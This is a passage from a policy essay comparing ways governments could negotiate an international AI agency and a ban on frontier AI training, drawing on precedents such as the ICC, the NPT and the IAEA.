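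Guerreschi cites the International Criminal Court as proof that campaign groups and small states can create an important institution. Trinidad and Tobago did revive the idea at the United Nations in 1989, and a large coalition of groups campaigned for it. But China, India, Russia and the United States have never joined. When President Vladimir Putin visited Mongolia in September 2024, the country was obliged as a member to arrest him under the court's warrant, but it did not.

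The court can still be useful without the major powers, because it can try crimes committed on its members' territory. An AI agency could similarly certify regulators or trace chips among the countries that accepted it. A halt to frontier AI would need the major powers, because one large non-member could continue development and create the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. A vote like the one in Rome could therefore create an agency but not an effective ban.

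The Rome negotiators also completed their package by giving the court power over the crime of aggression without defining it, because they could not agree on a definition. Governments adopted one in 2010, and the court's jurisdiction over the crime began only in 2018. If AI negotiators left the training threshold blank to finish on time, they might take as long to set it.

### Four other ways to negotiate

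Governments could also found an agency first, let the United States and China write a draft, ask the General Assembly to call a conference, or start with a framework convention. The table compares these routes with Guerreschi's assembly.

| Route | Who convenes it | How governments decide | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent assembly | At least seven states | Weighted majority | The United States and China stay away |
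| Agency first, treaty later | Any willing group | The founders agree on a statute | No ban follows, or rival agencies appear |
| US-China draft opened to others | The two governments | Both must agree | Either refuses, or others will not join |
| General Assembly conference | A majority of UN members | Consensus or a two-thirds vote | Leading AI states vote no and stay out |
| Framework convention | The UN or a group of states | Agreement on general duties, then on each protocol | The protocols that contain real limits |

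The agency-first route already has a candidate, the World AI Cooperation Organization, though it was not designed to carry out inspections. China and 28 other countries founded it in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. If the United States and its allies founded their own agency, as Belfield expects, the countries negotiating a later treaty would have to choose between the two, merge them or create a third. Governments that found an agency first should therefore agree on common technical standards early, so that one agency could use another's chip register.

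A US-China draft is attractive mainly because few people have to agree. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, and add restrictions as political support grew. MIRI expects the founding powers to carry much of the cost early on, when many countries are still outside the agreement and few are paying to monitor them.

Even if the two powers agreed, other countries might resent a text they had not helped to write. Guerreschi made this objection in 2025, adding that outsiders could not judge the progress of secret talks. There is some evidence of such resentment. Villalobos and Maas report that India still refuses to sign the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, partly because it had no role in the negotiations. But the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT, and nearly every country joined. In the AI case, the two powers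 could reduce resentment by bringing in chip suppliers and large developing countries before the text was final.

The United States and China would also need to agree on the subject of the negotiations. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they had not done so before their 2024 talks in Geneva. A joint draft could cover both extreme risks and export controls, but then a dispute over chips could delay the limits on AI.

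No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so a majority could call a treaty conference against the wishes of the United States or China. Unless the participants choose another rule, the Vienna Convention lets such a conference adopt a treaty by two-thirds of the states present and voting. So far the Assembly has created only a forum for discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Before that meeting, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against two days of scripted national statements. A second session, due in May 2027, could help governments find common ground, but they would need a new mandate to negotiate a treaty.

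A framework convention could bring more governments into the negotiations. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes one that would cover the benefits of AI, its global risks and how governments make decisions about it, with protocols on the most urgent issues. Villalobos and Maas add that countries in such a convention know they will be included in later talks. That matters to small states that fear being left out. But governments can also reach agreement by excluding the hardest cases. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, makes exceptions for national security and defence. An AI ban with those exceptions would not cover some of the projects that rivals fear most.

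Governments can combine these routes. The United States and China could write a draft and then submit it to the General Assembly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the NPT. This would keep the hardest bargaining between the two countries whose consent matters most, but still let other countries demand changes.

### One process or two?

Negotiators can offer each side more in a single process. China might accept inspectors in return for chips, and poorer countries might accept limits in return for computing power and a share of the profits. Negotiators working only on a ban would mostly be asking countries to give things up.

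The same negotiators could also make the definitions in the treaty and the agency's mandate match. Suppose one conference banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP and another gave an agency the right to inspect only sites with more than 1,000 H100s. A company with 999 chips could break the ban in about 12 days, and inspectors would have no right to enter. Separate conferences could close this gap only if governments agreed to reopen one of the texts.

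A joint process also reduces the risk that governments create only the treaty or only the agency. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, and an AI agency without a ban might spend decades comparing tests. But negotiating the two together can also leave governments with neither. This happened in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the order of steps. Governments founded the IAEA eleven years later by agreeing on a much weaker agency and postponing the ban.

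Separate processes let governments start with what they can already agree on. To use invented figures, suppose an agency has a 70 per cent chance of success on its own, and that a ban would then have a 40 per cent chance. Governments would end up with both in 28 per cent of cases and with only the agency in another 42 per cent. If the agency alone is worth a quarter as much as the two together, a package is the better choice only if its chance of success is above

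0.28 + (0.42 × 0.25) = 0.385

or 38.5 per cent. The trades would therefore have to raise the chance of getting both by more than a third. A government worried mainly about misuse would value the agency alone more highly, which makes two processes look better. For a government that thinks only a halt can prevent disaster, the agency alone is worth very little, and even a small improvement in the odds of a ban would justify a package.

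A working agency can also correct mistakes before governments write them into a treaty. The American experts of 1946 relied partly on the belief that uranium was scarce enough to control at the mine, but by the 1950s, according to Summerscales, prospectors had found far more of it. The experts also believed the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so nobody could use it in a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe note is technically impossible. AI inspectors may discover similar errors when they first try to check what a large data centre is computing, and it would be better to find them in a trial than after governments have signed a treaty.

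But an agency's early members can become attached to its existing arrangements. Countries that joined for computing power and training courses might oppose turning it into an inspection body, and a country that disliked the ban could use its seat to delay preparations for it. The founders could limit such obstruction by writing into the statute that the agency will take on duties under later treaties, and by letting only the parties to each treaty vote on how the agency enforces it.

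These considerations favour two steps for a government that wants a halt but cannot get one soon. First, a group of states could found a modest agency that would start counting chips and testing inspection methods right away. States should then negotiate the training limit and the right to inspect for it together, because rivals are unlikely to accept one without the other, and both should take effect on the same day.

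Negotiators would also have to decide which states must ratify the ban before it takes effect. The test-ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, which is far too many. Nine of them have not ratified it, so it is still not in force. An AI ban might need only the United States, China and the main chip suppliers. Washington or Beijing could still block it, but neither is likely to stop the banned work while the other remains free to continue.
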